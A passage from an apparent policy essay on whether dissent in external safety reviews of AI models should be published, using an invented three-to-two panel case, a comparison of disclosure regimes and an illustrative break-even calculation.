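People who hold these positions may agree that safety matters more than a company's embarrassment but disagree about what would happen under each rule. Publishing the evidence is much more valuable if a dozen university groups can rerun a disputed test than if rerunning it requires access to the model's internals. Publishing is also safer if reviewers can separate the useful evidence from instructions for an attack.

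The argument for describing the gaps depends on how developers would react to a stricter rule. If they would give reviewers the same access anyway, redactions do little for the public except protect it from information hazards. If they would withdraw most of that access, the public might get complete reports from reviewers who knew much less. A law that guaranteed access would weaken this argument considerably.

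The value of confidential reporting depends most on whether officials would understand an objection and act on it before the release. A regulator that takes six months to read a report is of little use if the developer releases a new model every two months.

### A panel that splits three to two

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule affects what people learn. A developer must add expensive safeguards if its model can complete at least 10 of 40 laboratory planning tasks without help. The model completes 12, but a tester corrected a small mistake during four of them. Three of five reviewers count eight successes and conclude that the model is below the threshold. The other two count all 12, because a real user could correct such mistakes too. One of them would release the model with extra monitoring, and the other would wait. The developer releases it without the safeguards.

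| Regime | What the public would learn | What the public would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | The panel found the model below the threshold, and why | That anyone disagreed |
| METR's November 2026 study | Most of the panel found the model below the threshold, and the developer redacted important test results | The size of the minority, its reasons and the two counts |
| FDA advisory committee | Before release, the three to two vote, each reviewer's name and reasons, the two counts and the developer's case | Trade secrets |
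| Confidential report to a regulator | Nothing, or one more objection in an annual total | Everything else, although the regulator would know it |

People who see only the single judgment will be too confident in it. Suppose that before the review the model was equally likely to be above or below the threshold, and that each reviewer is independently right 70% of the time. The majority of a five-person panel is then right about 84% of the time, so if it judges the model to be below the threshold, there is a 16% chance that the model is above it. But someone who knows the vote was three to two should put that chance at 30%, because two votes on each side cancel out, leaving one reviewer's judgment. After a unanimous vote, the chance would be only about 1%. Real reviewers study the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, so the differences would probably be smaller.

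The reasons are more useful than the vote because they show that the panel is divided over whether a tester's correction counts as help. Running another 40 tasks would not settle this, but the developer could settle it for the next model by defining "without help" more precisely. Of the four regimes, only the FDA's would reliably let outsiders point this out before the release.

A vote about a threshold is also different from a vote about release. METR, for example, had doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold but still agreed that the risks were low. In the invented case, a headline reporting that two of five reviewers opposed the release would be wrong about one of them.

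### An illustrative break-even test

Publication may make reviewers raise fewer concerns but make developers take each one more seriously. A simple, purely illustrative calculation shows when the second effect outweighs the first.

In a confidential review, let *p* be the chance that a reviewer with a concern raises it, and *r* the chance that a raised concern changes the developer's decision. Let *q* and *s* be the corresponding chances in a public review. A concern then changes the decision with probability *pr* in a confidential review and *qs* in a public one, so publication makes a concern more likely to change the decision if *qs* is greater than *pr*.

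| Assumption | *p* | *r* | *pr* | *q* | *s* | *qs* | Better on this count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | Publication |
| Publicity hardly affects the developer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Confidentiality |
| Publicity silences most reviewers | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | Confidentiality |
| Private concerns usually succeed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | Confidentiality |

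With the other starting values unchanged, the result reverses if *s* falls below about 0.27 or *q* falls below 0.4. In the last row, so few reviewers would raise a concern that publication could not give the better result even if every published concern changed the decision.

The earlier cases give a rough range for the fall from *p* to *q*. If publication reduced concerns by 44%, as much as voiced dissents fell at the Fed, *q* would be about 0.45 and *s* would have to exceed about 0.36. If publication had almost no effect, as with most referees at the Elsevier journals, nearly any increase in the developer's attention would be enough.

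There is much less evidence about *r* and *s*. OpenAI acted on half of the 22 recommendations its reviewers made for gpt-oss, which might suggest an *r* of 0.5. Publication would then have to raise the success rate to more than two-thirds to make up for a fall in concerns raised from 0.8 to 0.6. But most developers would accept a recommendation about a test more easily than advice to delay a release, so *r* is probably lower for dissents.

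A review published after release can affect that release only if the developer expected publication and acted on the concern beforehand. Otherwise, *s* is no higher than *r* for that decision, and any benefit has to come from later decisions.

The formula counts every changed decision as an improvement, although some concerns are mistaken and needless delay does harm. It also treats all concerns as equally serious, so the fall from *p* to *q* overstates the loss if publication mainly discourages trivial complaints and understates it if reviewers withhold their most serious doubts. A concern raised in softer language still counts as raised. The formula also leaves out the harm from publishing dangerous or commercially valuable details, and what other developers and the public learn from a dissent that changes nothing at the time.

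Developers might also commission fewer reviews if they had to publish them. In the starting example, a 40% drop in reviews would reduce the figure for publication from 0.24 to about 0.14, below the 0.16 for confidential reviews.
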